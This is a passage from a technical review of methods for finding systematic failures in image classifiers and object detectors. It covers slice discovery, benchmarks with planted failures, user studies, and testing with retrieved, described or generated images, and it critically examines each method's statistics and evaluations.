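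The correction can become unstable. On railway scenes, it gave an error rate of 100% for young people with dark skin. The paper lists this as 46 points above an average of 64%, which implies that the formula gave an impossible 110% that was then capped at 100%.

### Relations that tags cannot express

A detector may miss bicycles that are partly hidden by a person. The tags "partly hidden: yes" and "person nearby: yes" match these bicycles, but they also match a bicycle behind a parked car with a pedestrian beside it, because they don't record what is hiding the bicycle. A tag for "hidden by a person" would fix this case, but covering every ordered pair of 80 kinds of object would take 6,320 tags for this one relation. Similarity causes the same problem, for example when a detector mistakes a rubbish container for a truck because the two look alike.

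Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a method from Apple, therefore replace tags with whole phrases, which they call hypotheses. The method examines individual objects, including objects a detector missed and things it wrongly detected. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and lists likely failures, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A vision-language model writes captions for objects in a sample of the images. The language model picks out recurring attributes and values from the captions, such as "hidden by a person" or "hidden by a car", and turns them into more hypotheses.
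3. The vision-language model receives each object with each hypothesis and answers whether they match.
4. A statistical test checks whether the detector makes more errors as the match gets stronger.

The third step does not use the bare answer. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a number, called a logit, for every word it could choose. GH-ESD takes the logits z for "yes" and "no" and computes

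c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This matching score lies between 0 and 1. Logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a score of 0.88. In a test on part of the team's data, these scores worked much better than having the model output a number directly.

In the last step, GH-ESD keeps objects with scores above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It then moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the detector's errors against the scores in each window. The hypothesis passes if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. A slope of 0.2 means that the error rate would rise by 20 percentage points if the score went from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues reason that false matches by the vision-language model should not produce a steady rise.

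This rule is weaker than a test for a steady rise, because one steep window is enough, and a window can contain as few as five objects. It can also reject a real failure. If a detector misses 60% of bicycles hidden by people at every match strength, the line is flat and the rule rejects the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation and statistical significance, and it worked about as well on GESD, their benchmark of known failures.

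They then used the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to repair a standard detector, using 3,252 COCO training images that contain bicycles. Ordinary further training on these images raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that used the hypothesis raised it to 33.6. The second method groups objects by class and by whether the image contains a strong match. It gives all groups equal weight at first, then gradually increases the weight of groups with high losses.

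The five-point advantage may not come from the hypothesis. The second run used a learning rate five times as high, so each step changed the network more. Weighting the groups equally would also make bicycles count as much as more common objects, such as people, even without the hypothesis about hidden bicycles. The gradual reweighting cannot have contributed much, because over about 2,000 training steps at the stated settings, a group whose loss was higher by 1 throughout would gain only about 2% in relative weight. A run with the same settings but with groups based only on class would show how much the hypothesis added.

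### Chance findings and missing words

Naming a slice makes it easier to act on. A developer who knows that a detector misses bicycles behind people can photograph more such scenes and test the claim on new images. But a search through thousands of names will also turn up slices on which the model did badly by chance.

Chung and colleagues give the example of eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, which together have a 34% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). HiBug2 makes far more comparisons, and it filters slices by size and by the 20-point margin instead of testing their significance. If a model is right 80% of the time under every condition, it will get five or fewer images right in about 3.3% of random groups of ten. A search through 10,000 such groups would therefore report about 330 false error slices. A slice of ten images is weak evidence of a real failure,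 though larger slices are much safer and HiBug2's repair results suggest that it finds some real failures.

Chung and colleagues compare each slice with the rest of the data and require the difference in loss to be both statistically significant and large relative to the normal spread of losses. To limit false alarms over a long search, they give the tests a shared budget. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery restores some.

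Comparing every pair among 100 groups would take 4,950 tests. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, instead compares each group once, with people who differ from it on every attribute, such as young women with men who are not young. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Its documentation also warns against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, treats slices found by searching the results as candidates that still need confirmation. A developer of an image model could confirm them on labelled images that the search did not use.

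Statistical analysis can't identify a condition that is missing from the vocabulary. If the safety experts did not list snow, Gannamaneni and colleagues' method cannot report that a model fails in snow, whereas Domino or Spotlight might group the snowy images without naming the condition. HiBug2 and GH-ESD have larger vocabularies, but these still depend on what a language model proposes or on what appears in a sample of images. HiBug2 can also predict slices beyond those it has found, by swapping one tag for a similar one or by having GPT suggest combinations, but both approaches recombine tags already on the list. Performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% below the overall level, depending on the task and the method.

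The available images also limit which failures can be found, even with a perfect vocabulary. GH-ESD's language model can propose a failure that nobody has photographed, but the last step needs example images to test it. The hypothesis "cars occluded severely by trees" remained undecided because too few objects matched. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage and biases of the evaluation images limit what any such method can find, and that statistical analysis may miss failures with few examples.

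## Testing the methods on known failures and on human users

A developer who runs a slice discovery method gets a list of candidate error slices but cannot tell which failures it missed. Chen and colleagues wrote when they introduced HiBug2 that "error slices have no ground truths." Nobody has a complete list of failures for any real model, because making one would mean scoring the model on every group of images a person could describe.

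Without a list of a model's true failures, nobody can calculate what share of them a method finds, or what share of its proposals are false alarms. The error rate of a proposed slice is easy to measure, but a high rate doesn't show that the failure is systematic, since any random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%. Researchers have therefore tested the methods on models with failures that they planted or catalogued themselves. One team instead asked people to interpret the slices, then checked whether their interpretations were correct.

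### Domino's 1,235 settings

Before 2022, most evaluations covered only a few slices or relied on researchers' impressions of them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built a much larger test alongside Domino, their clustering method. It has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model trained on it, and labels for at least one slice on which the model's accuracy is at least ten percentage points lower. 984 settings use photographs from CelebA or ImageNet, 221 use chest X-rays, and 30 use EEGs, twelve-second recordings of brain activity used to detect seizures.

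The team created the failures by altering the data. To create a rare slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. To create a misleading correlation, they resampled the images until the label and another attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8. To create a mislabelled slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of the images in a subclass.

Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the settings, while no earlier method exceeded about 24%. It missed the rest even though the scoring counted only the best match among the slices it proposed. When naming slices in photographs, Domino ranked the right phrase first for 35% to 41% of them, with the lowest rate for rare slices.

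The 36% may also understate performance, because a trained model can have failures that nobody planted, and finding those doesn't count toward a method's score. To remove this problem, the team also simulated models by drawing their answers at random. On photographs, a simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it, with no pattern to its other errors. Domino's average Precision@10 on these models was 0.57 for photographs, 0.77 for X-rays and 0.70 for EEG recordings. But the simulated failures were unusually severe, since 40% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is worse than random guessing.

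Eyuboglu and colleagues also included a baseline that sorts the images into the cells of the confusion matrix, such as all the pictures without birds that the model labels "bird". This baseline did better than Domino's mixture model on the correlation slices from photographs because of how those slices are defined. If birds usually appear against the sky, the slice consists of birds without sky and sky without birds. A model that relies on sky misses the first group and wrongly flags the second, so its two kinds of error nearly coincide with the slice.

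Correlation slices account for 706 of the 1,235 settings, or 57%. Much of the benchmark therefore tests for slices that a table of errors can find, although a person would still have to look at the missed birds and notice that the sky is missing. Clustering helped more with rare and mislabelled slices. On those slices, Domino's mixture model reached a Precision@10 of 0.64 on photographs, about twice that of the next-best method using the same embeddings.

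### SpotCheck and models with fully known failures

Counting false alarms requires knowing every failure a model has. Plumb and colleagues made this possible with SpotCheck, also from 2022, which uses computer-drawn images of squares, rectangles, circles and text. In each dataset, six to eight features vary, such as colour, size and texture, and a network classifies whether each image contains a square. To plant a failure, the team chose a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a striped orange square with text on a speckled background, and gave every training image with that combination the wrong label. The trained networks were right on 99% of the images outside the planted failures and on almost none inside them, so few other failures were possible.

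Wrong labels are a crude way to make a model fail, so the team tried gentler methods on 50 further configurations. Mislabelling only half of the images in each chosen group produced the intended failures in 36 configurations, and mislabelling 30% produced them in five. Leaving the group out of training altogether produced them in none, so the coverage gaps in the training set did no serious harm on images this simple.

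SpotCheck scores a method in two steps. A proposed slice belongs to a known failure if at least 80% of its images come from that failure. The method has found a failure if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Several slices can count together because a reader who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the model fails on zebras. The two scores are

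discovery rate = known failures found / all known failures

false discovery rate = proposed slices that belong to no known failure / all proposed slices

Suppose a model fails on zebras and on elephants, with 100 test images of each, and a method proposes three slices:

1. 50 images, of which 45 are zebras from the first failure.
2. 40 images, of which 15 are zebras and 25 are giraffes that the model usually gets right.
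3. 50 images, of which 40 are zebras that were not in the first two slices.

Slice 1 is 90% zebras and slice 3 is 80% zebras, so both belong to the zebra failure. Together they contain 85 of its 100 images. The method found the zebra failure but not the elephant failure, so its discovery rate is 1/2. Slice 2 belongs to neither failure, which makes the false discovery rate 1/3.

Plumb and colleagues calculated the false discovery rate only for configurations in which a method found something, and only over the top-ranked slices needed to find it. The published rates are therefore lower than the share of false alarms a user would see when reading the whole list.

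The main test used 100 configurations with one to three failures each, and each method could propose ten slices. The team then repeated the test with COCO photographs. A network had to detect whether a picture contained an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the planted failures were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. The team dropped 25 of the 90 configurations because the network had not learned all the intended failures, leaving 65. Because photographs are harder, the team lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. They could not calculate a false discovery rate for COCO, since these networks may also have failures the team did not plant.

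| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Barlow is a 2021 method that separates errors with a decision tree. Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, came first in both tests. All four methods did far worse on photographs, even with the looser thresholds.

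### Why the ranking changes

Spotlight beat Domino on synthetic images but lost to it on COCO. The embeddings partly explain this. Replacing Domino's CLIP embeddings with the classifier's own raised Domino's discovery rate on synthetic images from 0.64 to 0.80, level with Spotlight. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, so it probably represents photographs better than drawings of striped squares.

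That experiment does not explain why Spotlight dropped as low as 0.14 on COCO, but Spotlight's settings may have contributed. For the synthetic images, the team tuned each method on 20 spare configurations. Raising Spotlight's minimum region size from 0.5% to 1% of the images increased its discovery rate from 0.49 to 0.88, while a minimum of 4% lowered it to 0.48. PlaneSpot's rate ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, depending on how heavily it weighted the model's confidence. The team could not tune the methods for each COCO model, and a developer with an ordinary model can't either, because there are no known failures to tune against.

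The ranking changes again on other data. In a smaller test with bird photographs from the OpenImages collection, PlaneSpot scored 0.61, Domino 0.57 and Spotlight 0.56, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, so they were practically tied. When Yu and colleagues tested the methods on settings from Domino's framework, PlaneSpot came last, behind Domino and Spotlight. Ranking first on other people's images is therefore not a good reason for a developer to choose a method.

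### Several failures at once

All the methods found a smaller share of a model's failures when it had more of them, mainly because they tended to merge different failures into one slice. For example, a slice of 50 misclassified zebras and 50 misclassified elephants contains only real failures, but each animal makes up just half of it, so under the 80% rule the slice matches neither failure. A person looking at it might conclude that the model fails on all animals.

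Plumb and colleagues traced what happened to the images in the synthetic failures each method missed. For PlaneSpot, 57% of these images were in merged slices, compared with 39% for Barlow, 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. Most of the merged failures the team inspected were easy to tell apart on a map, so the embeddings were usually not the cause. The weight these methods give to errors probably contributes to the merging, because images from two different failures are alike in being misclassified.

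According to Plumb and colleagues, Domino's framework tested models with only one planted failure each, which may have made the methods look better than they are. The number of failures can also change which method performs best. On COCO, Domino found more failures than PlaneSpot when each model had a single broad one, such as failing on images of zebras, but PlaneSpot found more when there were several. Every method had more trouble finding narrow failures, such as those on images of elephants with people, than broad ones.

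### GESD and real detector errors

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from real model errors, because real detectors seldom fail as a result of someone mislabelling every example of a condition. The benchmark tests methods such as their own GH-ESD, which checks written hypotheses about failures. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three computer-vision researchers studied the pooled errors and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. These include dumpsters mistaken for trucks, closed umbrellas that the detectors missed, and paper mistaken for a book. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices and correcting the outlines.

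Finally, the team replaced the models' answers on everything outside the 42 slices with the correct ones. Every remaining error belongs to a listed slice, so a method can't lose points for finding a failure the experts overlooked. But this also removes the scattered mistakes that a method would normally have to distinguish from systematic ones, so the methods would probably score lower on an unaltered detector.

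On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. The gap was 0.05 for the top five objects and 0.13 for the top twenty. Two older methods scored about 0.3, but one, FACTS, works on whole images, so the team had to count an image as wrong if it contained any error.

GH-ESD can score highly even when it describes the failure incorrectly. In one segmentation slice, the model drew the outlines of partly hidden airplanes too large. GH-ESD's best match was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", which scored 0.9. For Apple logos mistaken for apples, its best match was "partially occluded apple", which scored 0.7. Precision@10 measures whether the right objects are in the slice, and the overwriting may make those objects easier to find. No airplane errors remain outside the airplane slice, so a method that returns badly outlined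 airplanes will score well under any description.

Zhang and colleagues checked the descriptions separately by asking a language model whether each one meant the same as an expert's. Of GH-ESD's 102 slices, 74% matched an expert slice, and together they covered 90% of the expert slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71%. Few developers would read thousands of slices, so the shorter list is an advantage. However, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which GH-ESD also used to write its hypotheses, so it may have favoured its own phrasing.

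Some older benchmarks are now too easy to show differences between the methods. On Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, Domino, FACTS and GH-ESD all scored a Precision@10 of 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. In *CB-SLICE*, Domino scored only 0.62 on the same dataset, with a different kind of classifier. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the dataset and measure have the same names.

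### What people conclude from a slice

The benchmarks compare sets of images, but a developer has to turn a set of images into a claim, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", before deciding what to do. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's claims were correct. They trained a network to recognise the objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures, and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the images in which the network had missed the object, for a total of 60 slices.

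Fifteen computer science students with some experience in machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing where the slices came from. For each slice, they saw up to 20 images with the errors outlined in red. They wrote one hypothesis describing the group on which the model seemed to fail, then marked the images that fitted it. Three students saw each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

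To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test images of that class by similarity to the description. They reviewed the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched the description, without knowing which method had produced the slice or how often the network had been wrong. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same class.

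By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from randomly chosen errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had performed best in both of Plumb and colleagues' main tests, but it did not clearly help people more than the random errors did.

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers looked for matching images and what they compared them with. They repeated the check in two other ways, both comparing the matching images with the whole class instead of a sample. In one of these, they also changed the search to look for images that fitted the description better than they fitted the class name alone.

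| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with whole class | Whole class and different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The order stayed the same, so the study is reasonable evidence that Domino helped, but much weaker evidence about how often a developer would be right. The participants were also students looking at familiar objects, and a radiologist reading slices of X-rays might do better or worse.

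Coherent slices were no more likely than less coherent ones to lead to correct hypotheses. People found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images on average, compared with 9 for random errors. But when a description fitted at least 15 images, it was correct only 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. This undermines the common practice of judging a method by the coherence of its slices.

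People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The count was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

### Checking a hypothesis on fresh images

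Johnson and colleagues think coherent slices mislead people because the methods that find them look for errors. In Plumb and colleagues' zebra example, the model is right about 90% of zebras with people, but a method that returns only the model's mistakes on these images produces a perfectly coherent slice with 0% accuracy.

The effect is still large when a slice includes some correct answers. If the model is right on a share *p* of a group, and the method is *r* times as likely to select a wrong answer as a right one, the expected accuracy in the slice is about

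p / (p + r(1 − p))

For the zebras, *p* is 0.9. If the method favours errors by a factor of 20, the slice's accuracy is 0.9 / (0.9 + 20 × 0.1), or 31%. If it doesn't favour errors, *r* is 1 and the formula gives the true 90%.

A developer should therefore treat each slice as a source of hypotheses and test each hypothesis on images chosen without regard to the model's answers. If the hypothesis is "the model misses zebras with people", the developer collects new photographs of zebras with people and counts how many the model gets right. Plumb and colleagues did this for the tench, using 120 new images from the web. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool for the same purpose that tries to find every image that meets a written criterion, including those the model gets right.

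A hypothesis about failures is best tested on entirely new images. Johnson and colleagues searched the same test images the methods had already used, so some of the errors that suggested a hypothesis could also have helped to confirm it.

The comparison images should come from the same kind of search as the images being tested, because a search tool can bias the selection. The network recognised broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs, but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". CLIP probably ranks clear, unobstructed views higher. If a developer uses CLIP to find broccoli on pizza and compares the result with all broccoli photographs, this bias could hide a real failure.

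Small samples also make accuracy gaps hard to measure. Suppose the network is right on 50% of the matching images and on 70% of 100 comparison images. With 40 matching images, the 20-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. With 15, the minimum in the study, the margin is about 27 points, so there may be no gap. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 180 images of each kind. Few datasets have that many examples of a rare condition, and Johnson and colleagues could not find even 15 for 44 of their 180 hypotheses.

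## Searching beyond the dataset with retrieved, described and generated images

Grouping a stop-sign detector's errors can't reveal that it fails in snow if none of the held-out images show snow. To test a model on conditions its dataset lacks, researchers have used photographs from the web, written descriptions, and computer-generated images.

### Retrieving photographs from the web

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built AdaVision, a tool for searching LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images, for pictures that a model gets wrong. A person starts by typing a topic, such as "stop sign", and then works through these steps with the tool:

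1. CLIP embeds the topic. AdaVision fetches the images with the nearest embeddings and runs the model on them.
2. The person marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and marks images that don't fit the topic.
3. AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, favouring those that the model got confidently wrong. It mixes their embeddings with the topic's and fetches the images nearest to the mixture.
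4. Two small classifiers, retrained on the person's marks after every round, predict which of the new images are failures and which are off topic. The likely failures appear first.

If the first failures are snowy stop signs, the mixture moves towards snowy stop signs and the next round contains more of them. The person can then rename the topic to match. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics in response to prompts, such as one asking what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see. AdaVision then shows GPT-3 these suggestions and the topics that have produced the most failures so far, and GPT-3 proposes more.

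Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried AdaVision on strong models. Sixteen tested an ImageNet classifier on bananas and brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on kitchens and elementary schools. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a plain version that searched only for the topic's name. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 found at least one topic that met their task's threshold of eight or ten failures, compared with 16 with the plain version. The detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, and the classifier predicted microwaves in images of kitchen counters that had none.

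The plain version lacked the topic suggestions, the automatic sorting and the adaptive search, so the user study can't show which of them helped. A separate test isolated the adaptive search. Across 12 broad topics, with 100 images retrieved for each, searches that also used earlier failures found more failures than searches by name alone.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino. They took five descriptions from each method for each of six ImageNet classes, retrieved new images from LAION-5B, and judged the first 50 that matched each description. They tested Domino with two ways of writing captions. The table shows how often two classifiers failed on the matching images.

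| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The topics that AdaVision users found by testing only ViT-H/14 also transferred to a different network. Domino's figures leave out the 62% of template captions and 33% of the others that were nonsense or didn't mention the right class, such as "a photo of setup by banana". Domino's sensible descriptions were still useful, since ViT-H/14 failed about six times as often on them as on a plain photo of the class.

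The comparison's setup favours AdaVision. Its five topics per class were those in which a person searching LAION-5B had found the most failures, and the test images also came from LAION-5B, although the researchers excluded any that users had already seen. Domino had only ImageNet's validation images, on which ViT-H/14 makes few errors.

To see whether they could repair the failures, the team trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images, 20 from each AdaVision topic. For comparison, they trained it on 600 ordinary web images of the same six classes.

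| Test images | Before | Ordinary web images | AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New LAION-5B images on the topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Google images on the topics | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Contrasting topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six classes in five other test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The contrasting topics included kitchens that do contain a microwave, and the results on these showed that the model had not simply stopped answering "microwave". The gain on Google images shows that the model learned more than the quirks of LAION-5B. But ordinary web images produced about half of the improvement on the topics, so only the other half is due to AdaVision's choice of images.

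AdaVision can find only what somebody has photographed and put online. LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well but is a poor source of medical or satellite images. CLIP's search also gets worse as descriptions become more complicated, especially when they involve relations between objects. This makes the rarest conditions harder to find, because they are often combinations that need a long description.

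### Testing a classifier with sentences

A condition missing from a dataset is usually easier to describe than to find in a photograph. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents DrML, a method that tests classifiers with text instead of images. The classifiers must take CLIP embeddings as input, so a researcher can feed one the embedding of "a photo of a gull in the forest" and check whether it predicts "water bird".

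It is not obvious that this should work. CLIP's training places a picture nearer to its own caption than to other captions, yet all the image embeddings lie in one region of the space and all the text embeddings in another. Researchers call the separation the modality gap. If x is the embedding of a picture and y the embedding of its caption, the gap is g = x − y. A linear classifier multiplies its input by a table of weights W, so

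Wx = W(y + g) = Wy + Wg

The picture and the caption get the same scores if Wg = 0. DrML relies on the gap being nearly the same for every pair and at right angles to the directions in which images differ. All training images therefore have the same value along the gap. If the classifier is trained with a penalty on large weights, putting weight in that direction would increase the penalty without helping to tell the classes apart. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues prove that Wg is exactly zero for one type of linear classifier if the gap is perfectly constant and the embeddings are suitably centred.

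In real data, the gap between image and text embeddings is only roughly constant. On COCO, the average gap for each kind of object pointed in nearly the same direction as the overall average, with a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. For individual image-caption pairs, the similarity was 0.70. Subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding, and the average text embedding from every text embedding, removes the constant part of the gap.

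The team trained a linear classifier to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO images. Its macro F1, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms and averages over the 80 kinds, was 0.68 on images and 0.54 on captions, rising to 0.62 on captions with the correction. Without the correction, the classifier's answers for an image and its caption agreed 96% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach because most pictures contain few of the 80 objects, and even an untrained classifier's answers agreed 86% of the time.

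To search for failures, DrML combines attributes into sentences. It makes 800 descriptions from 200 bird species and four places, rewords each with 80 templates, and averages the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label. The researchers tried this on Waterbirds, on a set of faces where 92.8% of the training images showed white people and 0.3% showed Black people, and on simple coloured shapes, where every triangle in training was orange and every square was green. The table compares the average probability from text with the accuracy on actual images.

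| Slice | Probability from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Land birds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Black faces | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| White faces | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

Text alone revealed that the classifier would fail on green triangles and orange squares, two combinations absent from its training images. But it also gave false alarms for pink and red triangles, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues count pink triangles as a correct finding because the training set had no pink shapes, but this confuses a coverage gap with a recognition failure.

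The same confusion affects their comparison with Domino. When the held-out images contained only orange triangles and green squares, like the training set, Domino could not find the failures. When the images covered every combination of shape and colour, Domino did group the failures, but its descriptions left out the colour. The researchers also fault Domino for missing the pink triangles, but there were hardly any failures among them.

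Across all slices, the results from text and from images had a correlation of 0.68 for birds, 0.72 for faces and 0.79 for shapes. When the team instead generated 20 pictures for each slice with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.59 for birds and faces and 0.53 for shapes. Some of the pictures were plainly wrong, as when the model drew Moscow's Red Square for the prompt "red square".

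Sentences can also serve as training data. Further training on descriptions of the failing slices raised accuracy on real images of water birds on land from 32.3% to 55.6%, and of land birds on water from 65.2% to 82.7%. Accuracy on Black faces rose by less than one percentage point. The method doesn't apply to classifiers that work directly on pixels, and it is poorly suited to conditions that are hard to describe in words, such as a texture or the exact angle of an object.

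### Generating images from combinations of conditions

A generated picture can test any classifier. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, use Stable Diffusion for this in a method called PromptAttack. An expert first lists the conditions that matter. For minivans, the team listed 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, including a neutral option for most attributes. That makes

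4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720

full combinations. At 16 images each, testing them all would take almost 300,000 images.

PromptAttack reduces this with combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. One prompt tests many smaller combinations at once. For example, "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" includes ten pairs of values, among them orange with snowy and rear with forest. Covering every pair takes at least 195 prompts, because each of the 13 × 15 = 195 pairs of a colour and a background needs its own. The viewpoint, size and weather can vary at the same time, so a set not much larger than 195 can cover all 651 pairs. By the same reasoning, covering every triple takes at least 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 prompts.

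| What the prompts must include | Fewest prompts possible | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 195 | 1.0% |
| Every triple of values | 1,170 | 6.3% |
| Every full combination | 18,720 | 100% |

Metzen and colleagues chose triples, and their 1,230 prompts were close to the minimum number needed. They generated 16 images for each prompt and ranked the prompts by the median probability that the classifier assigned to a label. Using the median limits the effect of a few badly drawn images on the ranking.

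Naming the conditions in the prompt greatly improves coverage. The team generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car." and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. The rarest combinations made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5%, compared with 1% for a perfectly even spread.

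The orange minivan prompt was the most effective at making several classifiers predict "snowplow". ViT-B/16 predicted it for 300 of 1,000 generated images. Changing only the colour, size or background of an ordinary minivan did not cause this error. The researchers suspect that the cues combine to produce it, because snowplows are often orange and usually stand in snow, and a view from behind would hide the plough. Failures like this are the reason to cover triples, because a set that covers only pairs may never include all the necessary conditions at once.

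### Failures of the generator

An error on a generated image may come from the generator. Stable Diffusion might draw something that actually looks like a snowplow, or ignore part of the prompt. Metzen and colleagues saw that some of the "rear" views were side views, the "people" were often missing from the background, and "lightning" produced a well-lit scene.

The first check compared classifiers on the same pictures. An older network, VGG16, labelled 25% of the orange minivans as snowplows, while a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, mislabelled only 1% this way. If the pictures had shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B should have labelled more of them that way. This is good evidence that the minivans were recognisable, but not that the pictures resembled photographs.

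As a second check, the team found 16 photographs in LAION-5B that matched the prompt. ResNet-50 and VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B labelled six, so the failure PromptAttack found also occurs on photographs. But the generated images greatly understated ConvNeXt-B's error rate, which was 1% on them and 38% on the photographs. The small sample can't explain this gap, since six out of 16 is consistent with a true rate of about 18% to 61%.

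A failure can also affect a smaller group than the prompt describes. In a test on pictures of people, a classifier limited to the labels for "human" and "ape" chose "ape" for up to 25% of the images from some prompts, including one for old African men with long hair. Those images looked much alike, so the researchers think the error is specific to a subgroup.

Generated images can be too easy as well as too strange, so a detector that does well on generated objects may still miss real ones. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, found generated objects in street scenes surprisingly easily. To check whether it was reacting to the sharp edges of the inserted patches, the researchers also tested it on plain white and grey ovals.

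### Choosing each prompt from earlier results

*Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) uses the results so far to pick the next prompt, whereas PromptAttack fixes its prompts in advance. Bayesian optimisation suits problems in which each measurement takes a lot of time or computation, and here testing one combination took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor.

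They tested a dog classifier that was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's own validation images. Weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint gave 1,032 possible combinations, after the team removed impossible ones such as snow inside a house. The search works as follows:

1. Test ten random combinations.
2. Fit a simple model that predicts accuracy from the attributes.
3. Test the untried combination that looks most likely to have a lower accuracy than any found so far.
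4. Add the result, refit the model, and repeat from step 3.

The best predictor with little data was lasso, a form of linear regression that sets unimportant effects to zero. It adds up a separate effect for each attribute value. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, blue dogs lower it by 20 points and night lowers it by 5. The model then predicts 65% for blue dogs at night, even if the search never tested that combination.

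To measure how well this works, the team first tested every combination, which took about 200 hours. The search then found the 103 least accurate combinations after about 300 tests according to one passage of the paper, and after about 410 (40% of all combinations) according to another. A random choice of 300 to 410 combinations would include only 29% to 40% of those 103.

Le Coz and colleagues also report that combinatorial testing was not much better than random selection at finding combinations on which the classifier is inaccurate. This is unsurprising, because combinatorial testing aims to include every small combination, whether or not the classifier fails on it. Their comparison is also flawed, because the 61 prompts they describe as covering every triple cannot do so. Eight colours, seven locations and three viewpoints alone make 168 triples, each of which needs its own prompt, so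 61 prompts are enough only for pairs.

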